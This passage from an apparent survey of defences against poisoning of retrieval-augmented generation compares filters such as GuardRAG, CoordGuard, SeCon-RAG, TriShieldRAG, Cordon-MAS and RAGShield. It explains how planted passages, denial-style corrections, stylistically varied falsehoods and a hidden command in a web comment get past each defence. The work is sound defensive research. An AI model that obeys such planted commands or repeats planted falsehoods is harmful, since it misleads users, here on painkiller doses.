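Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, return to the idea that planted passages cluster together. They examined 900 attacked questions, and in 896 of them the planted passages were closer to each other than to the honest ones. GuardRAG works as follows:

1. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, so that honest evidence remains after filtering, and removes near-duplicates.
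2. It measures the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour, sorts the distances and finds the largest gap between them. The middle of that gap becomes the threshold for grouping passages. If the distances were 0.30, 0.31, 0.33, 0.60 and 0.64, the threshold would be 0.465. A threshold above 0.702 counts as too loose, and the system then groups nothing.
3. It scores every group of at least three passages and removes the one with the highest score.

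The score is

S = r · log(n + 1) / (σ + ε)

where r is the similarity between the question and the centre of the group, n is the number of passages, σ is their average distance from the centre, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A large, tight group that closely matches the question scores highest. Nothing in the formula measures whether the group is right.

With five PoisonedRAG passages per question, the average attack success rate across six models was 4.0% on HotpotQA, 0.8% on Natural Questions and 8.0% on MS-MARCO. Jiao and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers. Splitting the five passages into groups of three and two hardly helped the attacker, who succeeded on 6% of questions. An attacker who could see the defence's feedback and choose the five least concentrated passages from 15 candidates succeeded on 23%, compared with 77% against an undefended system.

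An attacker can evade GuardRAG more simply by planting two passages, because GuardRAG never removes a group that small. Two passages were usually enough for the attack to succeed in PoisonedRAG's tests.

Legitimate passages can form tight groups too. When Jiao and colleagues added correct passages that paraphrased each other, accuracy without an attack fell from 90% to 72% because the filter removed an average of 3.6 passages per question.

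### When three passages become a majority

In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2027) planted three passages for each Natural Questions query, worded differently but supporting the same false answer. At least one reached the top five in 94.1% of trials. All three did in 52.9%, which gave the attacker a majority of the five.

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG favour the answer that most passages support, so they became more vulnerable as more planted passages were retrieved. The attack success rate (ASR) against them was 22.8% with one planted passage in the top five, 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three. These results don't contradict their guarantees, which don't cover a malicious majority. Two planted passages can also determine the answer when the three honest ones are irrelevant or disagree.

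Li, Guo and Xu propose a detector called CoordGuard. For each pair of passages i and j, it computes

W(i, j) = S(i, j) · min{ s(i), s(j) }

where S is the similarity between the two passages and s is the similarity of each one to the question. Taking the smaller s means that both passages must match the question. CoordGuard links the pairs whose W is unusually high for that question, scores each connected group by its similarity, relevance and size, and picks out the top group. In one mode it always removes that group. In the other it does so only if the score exceeds a threshold set on harmless questions.

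| Method | Accuracy without an attack | ASR when a planted passage is retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG | 21.6% | 51.2% |
| TrustRAG, stage 1 only | 29.9% | 31.3% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 21.7% | 27.0% |
| CoordGuard, always removing a group | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| CoordGuard, with a threshold | 31.5% | 33.1% |

The always-on mode has the lowest attack success rate but loses about two fifths of the correct answers. It removes passages for 90% of harmless questions, and most of the losses occur when the group it removes contains the only passages with the answer. The loss is much smaller on HotpotQA, at 1.6 percentage points.

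Removing the planted passages also doesn't usually restore the correct answer. Among the questions where the attack had fooled ordinary RAG, CoordGuard led to the correct answer for 21%, the attacker's answer for 12% and some other answer for 61%. Replacing the removed passages with lower-ranked ones raised the share of correct answers to 40%, but the lower ranks in that test contained no planted text.

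Of the several adaptive attacks the team tried, the most successful used less closely coordinated passages and raised the attack success rate (ASR) against the always-on mode to 29%. None of the attacks optimised the passages against the complete system. In a separate comparison on one sample of questions, the ASR was 15.3% against CoordGuard and 24.5% to 35.2% against GRADA. GRADA did worse as it gave more weight to relevance, which coordinated passages are designed to have.

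### Traces in the text and inside the model

Other filters look for signs that a text was written to fool a retriever or a model. The 2025 filter RAGuard uses perplexity to check each chunk for odd wording, and flags passages that match the question unusually well. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested RAGuard on HotpotQA with three models, where it cut PoisonedRAG's attack success rate from about 90% to between 4% and 8%.

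The same tests included false passages that the attacker had not adapted to the retriever. On Natural Questions with a Llama model, attacks using these passages succeeded on 36% of questions with the filter and 38% without it. The filter seems to detect how closely a passage matches the question rather than whether it is false. It may have stopped most of these attacks on HotpotQA because the passages named the same people and places as the questions.

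GMTP (gradient-based masked token probability) searches for words that an attacker inserted to raise a passage's retrieval score. It finds the words that contribute most to the passage's similarity to the question, hides them and has a language model predict them from the surrounding text. Words that are very hard to predict suggest tampering. This method is well suited to detecting the half-garbled strings of PoisonedRAG's white-box version, but a question copied in plain English should be harder to detect.

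RevPRAG examines the generator's activations, assuming that a poisoned prompt produces a recognisable pattern in them. Like the activation-based injection detectors, it needs access to the model's internals.

The attention-variance filter in *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) also needs those internals. Attention is the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it writes. Existing attacks concentrate attention on words that match the false answer, so a planted passage receives much more than its share. If aᵢ is the attention that passage i receives and ā is the average over k passages, the variance is

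V = (1/k) · Σ (aᵢ − ā)²

A high V suggests that one passage dominates, and the filter removes the passages responsible. When a tenth of the passages were malicious, the attack success rate for ordinary RAG reached 88.2% in the worst case. With the filter, the rate averaged 6.6% on multiple-choice RealtimeQA questions, close to the 6.1% for RobustRAG with keywords. The remaining passages are still in the same prompt, so the generator can combine them to answer multi-step questions, which is difficult under RobustRAG.

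An adaptive attacker can train against the signal by minimising

L₁ + λ · L₂

where L₁ is low when the model gives the false answer, L₂ is the attention variance, and λ sets the balance between them. InceptionRAG's split falsehoods usually got past a filter of this kind. Honest text can also trigger the signal. If only one of ten passages contains the answer, a good model should pay it far more attention than the rest.

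### Giving sources different weights

RA-RAG assumes that unreliable sources reveal themselves over many questions. It compares the answers that different sources give, estimates how reliable each source is, and then takes a weighted vote:

score(a) = Σ wᵢ, summed over the sources i that support answer a

Suppose each passage in the painkiller case has a weight of 0.9 if it comes from the national guidelines, 0.8 if it comes from the specialist society and 0.1 if it comes from the attacker's websites. Adding the weights gives 4 grams a score of 4.5, 3 grams a score of 1.6 and 8 grams a score of 0.2. Unlike a simple count, the weights distinguish the specialist society's minority answer from the attacker's, and a system could report every answer that scores above 1.

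But such weights are hard to obtain. If the system learns them by comparing sources, coordinated websites can raise each other's weights by agreeing. An attacker could also publish accurate pages until a site earns a good rating. The comment that names the pharmacy is on a respected site, so it would inherit that site's weight.

*ConflictRAG* (2026) rates sources on several criteria using TOPSIS, a method that ranks each option by how close it comes to an ideal one, and sets the importance of each criterion from the data. This chose the better source 7.1% more often than hand-written rules. The whole system gave 5.3% to 6.1% more correct answers than the best competing method for handling conflicts. Both results are for conflicting documents, and *ConflictRAG* reports no test against an attacker who imitates a credible source.

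### SeCon-RAG's claim to handle poisoning and conflict

Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SeCon-RAG*, argue that crude filters throw away useful text and that most defences have no rule for conflicting evidence. They aim to solve both problems with one design.

Before retrieval, SeCon-RAG uses a language model to reduce each document to its entities, its apparent purpose and the relations between the entities. It then applies two tests and removes a document only if both flag it. The first test flags documents that lie too close to the centre of a cluster, although the formula printed in the paper selects the distant ones. In the second, a language model compares the document's structure with that of ten documents per dataset that the team checked by hand, and flags the document if the similarity is low. This design assumes that poisoned documents cluster together and that each contains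 a false claim the surrounding text doesn't support.

After retrieval, the generator checks whether each passage fits the question, the other passages and its own knowledge. It labels each passage as poisoned, conflicting, irrelevant or trustworthy, and answers only from the trustworthy ones. The table shows accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) with GPT-4o on HotpotQA.

| Method | No attack | Injection test | 20% poisoning | 100% poisoning |
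|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 81.0% | 57.3% / 40.0% | 45.5% / 30.5% | 11.9% / 81.8% |
| Astute RAG | 81.0% | 72.7% / 14.5% | 77.3% / 11.8% | 67.3% / 24.1% |
| TrustRAG | 85.0% | 81.8% / 0.3% | 79.1% / 6.4% | 80.9% / 2.7% |
| SeCon-RAG | 86.0% | 83.6% / 0.3% | 79.1% / 5.5% | 83.6% / 2.4% |

SeCon-RAG resists this kind of poisoning well and doesn't lower clean accuracy. Its advantage over TrustRAG is small here, and with Llama 3.1 8B at 100% poisoning, SeCon-RAG had the higher ASR on HotpotQA (10.9% against 3.0%). The check after retrieval reduces the ASR more than the early filter does. In a test with Mistral at 100% poisoning, the ASR was 8% for the full system, 25% without the early filter and 56% without the check after retrieval.

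The evidence on conflict is much weaker. All three datasets consist of factual questions with accepted answers, so a system does best by finding the accepted answer and dropping the alternatives. The main experiments contain no questions on which honest sources legitimately disagree. SeCon-RAG also removes any passage it labels "conflicting" before it generates the final answer. The specialist society's 3-gram advice contradicts five guideline passages and probably the model's own knowledge, so it would fail two of the three checks.

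The injection test is also hard to interpret because it may not involve commands hidden in documents. Si and colleagues describe prompts with altered tokens that resemble users' queries, and they place the attack at the input rather than in retrieval. Chen, Wei and colleagues later tested explicit commands, which succeeded against SeCon-RAG between 4% and 14% of the time on HotpotQA.

Two teams have since found that coordinated passages are more effective against SeCon-RAG than its own results suggest. Li, Guo and Xu measured an ASR of 40.7% on a reduced version that splits the passages into two clusters and keeps the more consistent one, which was often the attacker's. Their figure may therefore be a poor measure of the check after retrieval. Chen, Wei and colleagues found lower rates, but still about ten times those for PoisonedRAG.

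### One document against five defences

Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, allowed the attacker one passage of up to 100 words per question. The passage states the correct answer, explains why earlier sources supposedly got it wrong, and presents the false answer as the correction. In their example, a passage about a television season says that many lists give 23 episodes, then claims they counted a two-part finale as one.

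This breaks the assumption that conflict exposes a falsehood, because the planted passage already includes an explanation for the conflict. Without the denial, the attack's average success rate fell by 17 percentage points. The number of clean passages made little difference. On Natural Questions, the attack still succeeded 83% to 93% of the time when 19 clean passages accompanied the planted one.

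The next table gives DenialRAG's ASR for every model and defence. Each cell lists the results for Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, in that order. The "reworded question" defence paraphrases the query before retrieval, and this version of InstructRAG prompts the model to be sceptical of the passages.

| Defence | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4 |
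|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 / 94 / 86 | 88 / 89 / 80 | 84 / 87 / 84 | 79 / 75 / 67 | 69 / 77 / 62 | 60 / 49 / 48 |
| Reworded question | 78 / 95 / 70 | 72 / 91 / 70 | 76 / 88 / 65 | 64 / 72 / 48 | 55 / 77 / 48 | 52 / 50 / 37 |
| InstructRAG | 86 / 92 / 84 | 81 / 79 / 77 | 46 / 62 / 36 | 18 / 24 / 18 | 19 / 28 / 19 | 28 / 23 / 18 |
| TrustRAG | 53 / 73 / 41 | 50 / 64 / 39 | 48 / 62 / 38 | 41 / 49 / 34 | 36 / 55 / 33 | 26 / 28 / 24 |
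| RobustRAG | 17 / 37 / 17 | 18 / 42 / 19 | 12 / 31 / 7 | 12 / 26 / 5 | 15 / 37 / 8 | 8 / 10 / 3 |
| Astute RAG | 77 / 86 / 75 | 52 / 45 / 46 | 33 / 39 / 27 | 68 / 65 / 60 | 8 / 8 / 8 | 62 / 45 / 47 |

A defence's strength depends heavily on the model. Astute RAG cut the attack's success rate to 8% with GPT-5.2 but hardly changed it with DeepSeek-V4. Zhurekbay and colleagues ran four other one-passage attacks against the same defences. Averaging their published rates over the six models and three datasets gives these figures.

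| Attack | No defence | Reworded question | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 53% | 49% | 30% | 50% | 19% | 31% |
| AuthChain | 67% | 64% | 40% | 44% | 19% | 40% |
| Direct injection | 74% | 73% | 30% | 64% | 19% | 26% |
| CorruptRAG | 74% | 71% | 42% | 61% | 20% | 39% |
| DenialRAG | 76% | 67% | 47% | 44% | 18% | 47% |

RobustRAG's attack success rate (ASR) is almost the same for every attack, as expected from a design that gives each passage one vote, however persuasive it is. But the study measured only ASR, so it doesn't show how many correct answers RobustRAG lost because of this design.

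TrustRAG barely affected PoisonedRAG in Zhurekbay and colleagues' experiments, whereas the TrustRAG paper reports a fall from 51% to 11% on Natural Questions. The two studies used different models, and Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. Their results look more like those of TrustRAG's stage 1 alone, so the two teams may not have run the same version.

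Newer models resisted some attacks better than others. With no defence, DenialRAG succeeded on 31% to 44% of questions with GPT-5.5, but CorruptRAG, which calls the correct answer outdated, succeeded on 69% to 91%. A model can use what it learned in training to reject a denial, but it can't easily determine whether a fact has changed since then.

### Spreading the falsehood across different styles

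Divide and Doubt attacks the other main assumption, that planted passages resemble each other. For each question, the attacker plants four passages that support the false answer in different styles and with different reasons, and a fifth that casts doubt on the evidence for the right answer without naming it. The attacker limits how much wording the passages share and gets no feedback from the defence.

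The table shows the published HotpotQA results, averaged over three models. For each question, five passages were planted and five were retrieved. An attack counts as a success only if the response contains the false answer and omits the true one. RAGDefender is another filter that groups similar passages.

| Defence | Explicit commands | PoisonedRAG | Divide and Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% | 91% |
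| InstructRAG | 28% | 79% | 81% |
| TrustRAG | 8% | 2% | 29% |
| SeCon-RAG | 9% | 2% | 26% |
| RAGuard filter | 7% | 6% | 64% |
| RobustRAG | 28% | 68% | 70% |
| Astute RAG | 26% | 48% | 63% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 39% | 93% | 92% |
| RAGDefender | 1% | 92% | 91% |

TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG still block most of the attacks, but much less reliably than before. When Chen and colleagues removed the limit on how much wording the attack passages could share, the clustering step caught many more of them, and in a related test the attack success rate against these two defences fell from 44% to 27%. The undefended system was equally vulnerable with or without the limit, so varied wording mainly helps the passages get past the filters.

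The number of planted passages also changes which defence looks best. TrustRAG held PoisonedRAG to a 2% success rate when the attacker planted five passages, but to about 50% in the DenialRAG study, which allowed one. RobustRAG did worse against five passages, at 68%, than against one, at 19%. The studies used different models and scoring rules, but the pattern fits how the defences work, since clustering needs several planted passages to detect an attack and voting works only when few are planted. An attacker who knows which defence is in use can choose the number of passages it handles worst.

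The attacks in the table used five commands per question, all meant only to produce a particular wrong answer. These commands probably resemble each other closely, which would explain why the clustering filters did well. A single command forms no cluster for the filters to detect, and in the DenialRAG study TrustRAG lowered the success rate of a single injection only from 74% to 64%.

### What the filters would do to the painkiller passages

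The poisoning experiments don't test honest dissent, so the entries below are inferences from how each method works.

| Defence | Two honest passages that give 3 grams | One comment that orders the reader to a pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | Stage 2 may drop them because they conflict with what the model knows | It forms no cluster, so stage 2 has to recognise it |
| GRADA | They may rank lower, with fewer similar passages to support them | It ranks low unless its chunk includes part of the article |
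| GuardRAG | It keeps them if they form their own group, which is too small to remove | It keeps a lone passage |
| CoordGuard | It may remove them if they are its top-scoring group | It keeps a lone passage |
| RAGuard filter and GMTP | They keep ordinary prose | They keep it if the wording is natural |
| Attention-variance filter | It keeps them unless they dominate the answer | It may remove the comment if the model starts to obey it |
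| RevPRAG | It should keep them if they don't produce the pattern of an attack | It may miss it if its training covered only false answers |
| RA-RAG | It gives them weight if the society has a good record | The comment inherits the site's good record |
| SeCon-RAG | It discards them as conflicting | It discards the comment if it recognises it as irrelevant or poisoned |

GuardRAG and CoordGuard could make a worse mistake with the five guideline passages. All five give 4 grams, probably in similar words, and match the question closely, so they could easily form the highest-scoring group. The filter would then remove the main answer and leave the generator with only the 3-gram, 8-gram and pharmacy passages.

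## Experiments on designs that combine several controls

A filter that relies on one difference between planted and genuine text fails once an attacker removes that difference. Combining several controls should make attacks harder, because a planted passage would have to get past all of them. Researchers published four such designs in 2026. TriShieldRAG (Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) screens documents, ranks them by trust and polls three language models. Cordon-MAS (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) keeps retrieved text away from the model that writes the answer. RAGuard (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) trains the retriever to avoid false passages, then checks how the answer changes when each passage is removed. (This two-layer design is unrelated to the 2025 filter and the benchmark of the same name.) RAGShield (Patil, 2026) checks digital signatures before documents enter the corpus.

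These are the strongest candidates for a single design that handles all three problems, but the researchers tested them only against planted falsehoods. The experiments included no disagreements between honest sources and no commands hidden in documents.

| Design | Controls | Cost per question | Attackers in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriShieldRAG | Document screen, trust ranking, vote of three models | 3 to 6 model calls | Fixed and adaptive |
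| Cordon-MAS | Claim extraction, audit, sufficiency check | 3 to 4 model calls | Fixed and adaptive |
| Two-layer RAGuard | Trained retriever, removal of the most influential passage | 6 model calls | Fixed only |
| RAGShield | Signatures, trust-weighted retrieval, contradiction checks | About 10 milliseconds, no extra model calls | Outsiders and insiders, some of whom know the defence |

### TriShieldRAG against a fixed and an adaptive attacker

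TriShieldRAG's first layer gives each document a suspicion score based on repetitive wording and on patterns typical of known attacks. It blocks the document if the score reaches 0.5. The second layer gives each remaining passage d a trust score:

trust(d) = 0.45 · p + 0.35 · c + 0.20 · r

Here p is a rating of the passage's source, c measures how much of the passage's wording also appears in the other retrieved passages, and r is the passage's relevance to the question. Relevance has the lowest weight because attackers write their passages to maximise it. The layer drops any passage that scores below 0.35.

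In the third layer, Claude, Mistral Small and a small Llama model each answer from the remaining passages. The system accepts an answer if at least two models give it. If all three disagree, it discards the least trusted third of the passages, retrieves again and holds one more vote.

Mohanty and colleagues tested the design on 100 questions per dataset, with five planted passages for each. The fixed attacker used the original PoisonedRAG passages, and the adaptive attacker knew how the defence worked. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

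| Dataset | Attacker | No defence | TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Fixed | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Adaptive | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Fixed | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Adaptive | 86% | 85% |

The success against the fixed attacker came almost entirely from the first layer, which blocked planted passages for 99 of the 100 Natural Questions targets. The adaptive attacker evaded that layer with all 500 planted documents in each of three corpora. This attacker was weak, as it had no access to the retriever and did not optimise the text. On Natural Questions, however, the passages adapted to evade the layer succeeded against the undefended system less often than the originals had.

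Once the attacker got past the first layer, the other two layers gave no measurable protection. On Natural Questions they seem to have made the results slightly worse, and the gap of six percentage points persisted over four runs. On HotpotQA the difference was within the normal variation between runs.

The experiment also favoured the defence by labelling every planted document as poisoned, which a real attacker would not do. This label gave planted documents a source rating of 0.1, while documents of unknown origin got 0.5. Even so, a planted passage can score as high as an honest one through its wording and relevance. In a made-up example, an honest passage with p = 0.5, c = 0.5 and r = 0.7 has a trust score of 0.54, and so does a planted one with p = 0.1, c = 0.9 and r = 0.9. If the planted passage had the source rating for unknown origin instead, it would score 0.72.

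### Why layers that read the same passages fail together

The trust ranking and the vote both depend on honest passages outnumbering planted ones. Mohanty and colleagues expected honest passages to get a higher wording score c as long as planted ones made up less than half of the retrieved set. When they varied the planted share, planted passages began to score higher at a share of 0.214 on Natural Questions, 0.251 on HotpotQA and 0.558 on MS-MARCO.

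Passages that support the same false claim tend to use the same words, so they can dominate the shared vocabulary while still a minority. The limit is higher on MS-MARCO, probably because its honest passages are short web extracts full of stock phrases. When five passages are retrieved, one planted passage makes up a share of 0.2, just under the limit on Natural Questions, and two are well over it. The team also tried to predict the limit from how similar the passages are. For MS-MARCO, they registered a prediction of less than 0.214 before taking the measurement. The measured limit was 0.558, and the team then withdrew the formula. For now, an operator would have to measure the limit for each corpus.

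Even the search index affects the planted share. Large systems use approximate search, which is faster but misses some of the passages an exhaustive search would find. If it finds a fraction r of the honest passages and all n planted ones, the planted share among k results becomes

n / (n + r · (k − n))

With one planted passage among five and r = 0.72, the planted share rises from 20% to about 26%, above the limit on Natural Questions. A company that tunes its index only for speed could therefore weaken its defence without noticing.

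In another test, Mohanty and colleagues put a fixed number of planted passages among the five and let the second and third layers handle them.

| Planted passages among the five | ASR | Average agreement between models | Questions where the repeat vote lost an honest passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
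| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

The models agreed most when all five passages were false and nearly every answer was wrong. All three read the same passages, so even though different companies trained them separately, their agreement reflected how consistent the passages were, not whether they were true. On several questions, Claude gave the right answer or pointed out a contradiction, but the two smaller models outvoted it with the planted answer.

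The trust ranking can't correct the vote, because planted passages distort both. Mohanty and colleagues describe how this could make the full system worse than no defence: planted passages rise in the trust ranking, the models disagree, and the system discards the least trusted passages, which are now the honest ones. That explanation is plausible but doesn't fit the controlled test well. In that test, the repeat vote lost honest passages mainly when few or no passages were planted, because the models had phrased the same fact differently. When the share of planted passages was higher, they seem to have been enough to mislead the models even without the repeat vote.

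One layer can make up for another's failure only if the two depend on different information. RobustRAG partly meets this condition by giving each copy of the model a different passage. TriShieldRAG's first layer also evaluates documents one at a time, so its result doesn't depend on what share of them the attacker planted, but the attacker found a way around that layer.

### Cordon-MAS turns documents into claims

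Cordon-MAS never shows a retrieved document to the model that writes the answer. Its designers argue that spotting a suspicious passage isn't enough, because a model can notice a contradiction and still repeat the false claim. They tested this by instructing an ordinary RAG system to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious text. On two datasets, the attack success rate fell only from 34% to 24%. A two-step version, which rated the passages as safe or dangerous before answering, lowered it to 10%.

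The result supports the general point, but its details are puzzling. Yu and colleagues report that the system with the contradiction prompt replied "I don't know" to 82% of the attacked questions. That figure and the 24% ASR add up to more than 100%, so some replies must have been counted both as "I don't know" and as successful attacks.

Cordon-MAS divides the work among four components, each of which uses a language model:

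1. The extractor reads the documents and writes each relevant claim on a "card" with fixed fields, such as the subject, the relation, the value and the source.
2. The auditor compares claims from different documents. It sees the cards but not the documents.
3. The gate decides whether the approved claims are sufficient, insufficient or conflicting.
4. The synthesizer writes an answer from the approved claims, if the gate lets them through.

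The auditor gives each claim a risk score:

R = I · (1 − S)

S is the share of other documents' claims about the same subject that agree with this one. I measures how much the answer changes if the system removes the claim. A claim with little support and a large effect is therefore the most suspicious. The auditor approves claims that score up to 0.45, rejects those above 0.65 and leaves out the ones in between as uncertain.

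The main test used about 50 questions from each of five datasets, including SciFact (scientific claims) and FiQA (finance). For each question, the attacker planted one document written in the style of Confundo, an attack that trains a language model to write false text that survives chunking and reranking.

| Method | SciFact | FiQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
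| Ordinary RAG | 62.0% | 18.0% | 8.2% | 20.9% | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| TrustRAG | 60.0% | 14.0% | 8.2% | 23.3% | 24.5% | 26.0% |
| Debate between models | 38.0% | 12.0% | 6.1% | 11.6% | 16.3% | 16.8% |
| RobustRAG | 44.0% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 9.3% | 6.1% | 14.3% |
| Cordon-MAS | 2.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

On every dataset, Cordon-MAS had the lowest ASR, and it worked about equally well with GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen models. The auditor contributed most. In a separate test, removing it raised the average ASR from 6% to 41%. Some of the protection may be accidental, because the extractor produced claims from only 28% of the planted documents that the system retrieved. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a better extractor might let more false claims through. The ASR also varied between runs. On SciFact, it was 2.0% with one random seed and 26.5% with another.

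### When planted documents support each other

The auditor uses agreement between documents as a sign of truth, so an attacker can defeat it by planting several documents that agree. When Yu and colleagues tested this attack, 70.3% of the planted claims passed the audit, and false claims got through the whole pipeline for 63.3% of questions.

It is less clear how often the final answer then repeated the falsehood. On SciFact, the attack success rate under collusion was 46.9%. It was 26.5% with an improved auditor that also used the model's own knowledge to judge whether each claim was plausible. An appendix table gives rates of only 8% to 10%, but the team estimated these from the audit results instead of judging the answers.

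Five planted documents in the style of CorruptRAG, which present the false claim as a correction, had an ASR of 26% on SciFact, compared with 62% against ordinary RAG. On Natural Questions, their ASR was 0%. This test used the improved auditor, which probably knew more about the general facts in Natural Questions than about the specialist research findings in SciFact. Yu and colleagues conclude that once an attacker controls several sources, the system needs evidence from outside the corpus.

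Cordon-MAS also refuses many legitimate questions. With no attack, it answered 60% of them on average and only 40% on HotpotQA, because the extractor reads each document separately and misses answers that depend on two. The answers it does give are more accurate than those of ordinary RAG. Multiplying the share of questions answered by the share of those answers that were correct gives the share of all questions answered correctly.

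| Dataset | Correct answers, ordinary RAG | Correct answers, Cordon-MAS |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 46% | 64% |
| MS-MARCO | 67% | 64% |
| Natural Questions | 66% | 39% |

The design takes 2.2 times as long as ordinary RAG and costs 2.8 times as much.

### Honest dissent and commands on claim cards

The painkiller case shows how the audit might treat an honest minority. The ten passages produce nine claims about the dose: five for 4 grams, two for 3 grams and two for 8 grams. Each 4-gram claim agrees with four of the eight claims from other documents, so S = 0.5 and R can't exceed 0.5, which is too low for rejection. Each 3-gram or 8-gram claim agrees with one of the eight, so S = 0.125.

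The auditor would therefore reject either figure if removing it changed the answer enough (I above about 0.74), and approve either if removing it had little effect. If the auditor approved both, the gate would probably classify the evidence as conflicting and block the answer, so the synthesizer might never carry out its instruction to acknowledge disagreement between claims.

The published rule for comparing claims also mishandles numbers. It treats two values as the same if they share more than half of their distinct words. "4 grams per day" and "8 grams per day" share three of five distinct words, so they would count as agreeing. If the software applies this rule as printed, it would count the guidelines as support for the attacker's dose.

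Cordon-MAS looks more promising against injection. Passage 10 contains no claim about the dose, so an extractor working as intended would return nothing from it, and the order to visit the pharmacy would not reach the next model. The separation resembles the injection defence in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, where the model that reads untrusted text has no tools. But the extractor still reads the command. It could follow it by inventing claims or leaving out legitimate ones, and the text fields on a card could carry the command to the next model. Yu and colleagues tested only false claims, so how well the cards stop commands is unknown.

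### RAGuard removes the passage that changes the answer most

The two-layer RAGuard starts with the retriever. Kumar and colleagues had a language model rewrite genuine passages with invented facts, contradictions or faulty reasoning. They then trained the retriever to rank each original above its false version by minimising

max(0, s(q, d⁻) − s(q, d⁺) + 0.2)

where s is the similarity between the question q and a passage, d⁺ is the original and d⁻ is the false version. The penalty disappears once the original leads by at least 0.2.

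The other layer answers the question with all five retrieved passages and then five more times, leaving out a different passage each time. Passage i gets the score

Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 · max(0, ΔHᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the similarity between the full answer and the answer without passage i, and ΔHᵢ is the drop in the model's uncertainty when the passage is missing. The system removes the passage with the highest score. It needs no examples of attacks and no access to the model's parameters, but it makes six model calls instead of one.

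The table shows the ASR on Natural Questions, counting only questions for which the system retrieved a planted passage. Kumar and colleagues ran the filter at only two of the four poisoning levels.

| Poisoned records | Questions | Ordinary retriever | Trained retriever | Either retriever with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 6.1% | 9.1% | Not run |
| 10% | 69 | 10.1% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
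| 20% | 139 | 2.9% | 6.5% | Not run |
| 30% | 190 | 5.3% | 6.8% | 0.0% |

Training the retriever lowered the attack success rate (ASR) at one level and raised it at the other three. Training did help the system find correct passages, although the retriever may have partly memorised its training questions. On a medical collection, training made almost no difference to the ASR, and there are no results for the filter.

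The filter reduced successful attacks to zero, but few had succeeded without it. At 10% poisoning, seven attacks succeeded with the ordinary retriever and five with the trained one. A system with a true failure rate of about 4% could still have no failures in 69 questions. Kumar and colleagues ran each condition once and state that zero is not a guarantee. They have not tested the filter on PoisonedRAG's passages, and they limit their claims to factual questions and embedding-based retrievers.

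They also identify the design's main weakness. If two planted passages both support the false answer, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so both get low scores. The team wrote software to remove passages one after another but has published no results for it. Like TriShieldRAG's vote, the filter depends on the combined effect of the retrieved passages, so an attacker who controls several of them can hide their influence.

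For the painkiller question, the two 8-gram pages would protect each other in this way, and so would the specialist society's two pages. If the society had only one page, the filter might remove it as the passage with the most unusual effect. Kumar and colleagues warn that an honest document can trigger the filter if it is unique or opinionated. Their work does not cover injections, but they suggest that some might make the answer unstable enough to detect. Detection seems likely for a command that replaces the whole answer, and less likely for one that adds a pharmacy's name to an otherwise correct reply.

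### Blocking attention between passages

Normally, a generator interprets each word in its prompt partly through the words before it, including those in earlier documents. SDAG, a 2026 defence based on sparse attention, blocks these connections between retrieved documents. One document can then no longer change how the generator represents another, but the generator can still use all of them when it writes the answer.

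Blocking attention between passages could weaken a planted passage that works by changing how the model interprets neighbouring ones, and it avoids the extra model calls that the other designs need. But the false claim or command still reaches the part of the model that produces the answer, and the model gets no information about who wrote each passage. In a comparison of defences, Patil lists SDAG as having neither provenance checks nor a way to detect insiders.

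### What a signature can prove

RAGShield adds that information before a document enters the corpus. Patil designed it for government services that answer questions about taxes and benefits, and compares planting documents to hiding malicious code in a software update. Each document carries a record with its source, the source's trust level, the time and a fingerprint of the text. The publisher signs the record with a private key. The fingerprint no longer matches if anyone changes the text, and the signature is missing or invalid if an outsider writes the document.

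Retrieval then takes the trust level τ into account:

score(q, d) = s(q, d) · τ(d)^α

When α = 1, a planted page of unknown origin (τ = 0.1) with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.09, while a signed guideline (τ = 1) with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.8. Further checks compare new documents with the existing corpus to catch insiders, who can sign false documents with a real key.

Patil tested the design on 500 Wikipedia passages and 200 questions.

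| Attacker | ASR, no defence | ASR, signatures only | ASR, full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attacker who hides text in a file | 8.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Insider with a valid key | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Insider who knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| Insider who edits existing documents | Not reported | Not reported | 17.5% |

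Signatures stopped every outsider but had no effect on insiders. A signature proves who published a text and that nobody has changed it since, but a publisher can still sign a false statement.

The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they seem, because the attacks succeeded at most 13% of the time even without a defence. Patil also simulated the signatures and wrote simplified versions of the competing defences. The full design had an ASR of zero at every threshold tested, which may mean either that it is stable or that the planted documents were easy to catch.

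Patil offers a formula for corpora in which only some documents have signatures:

ASR ≤ (1 − p) · ASR₀

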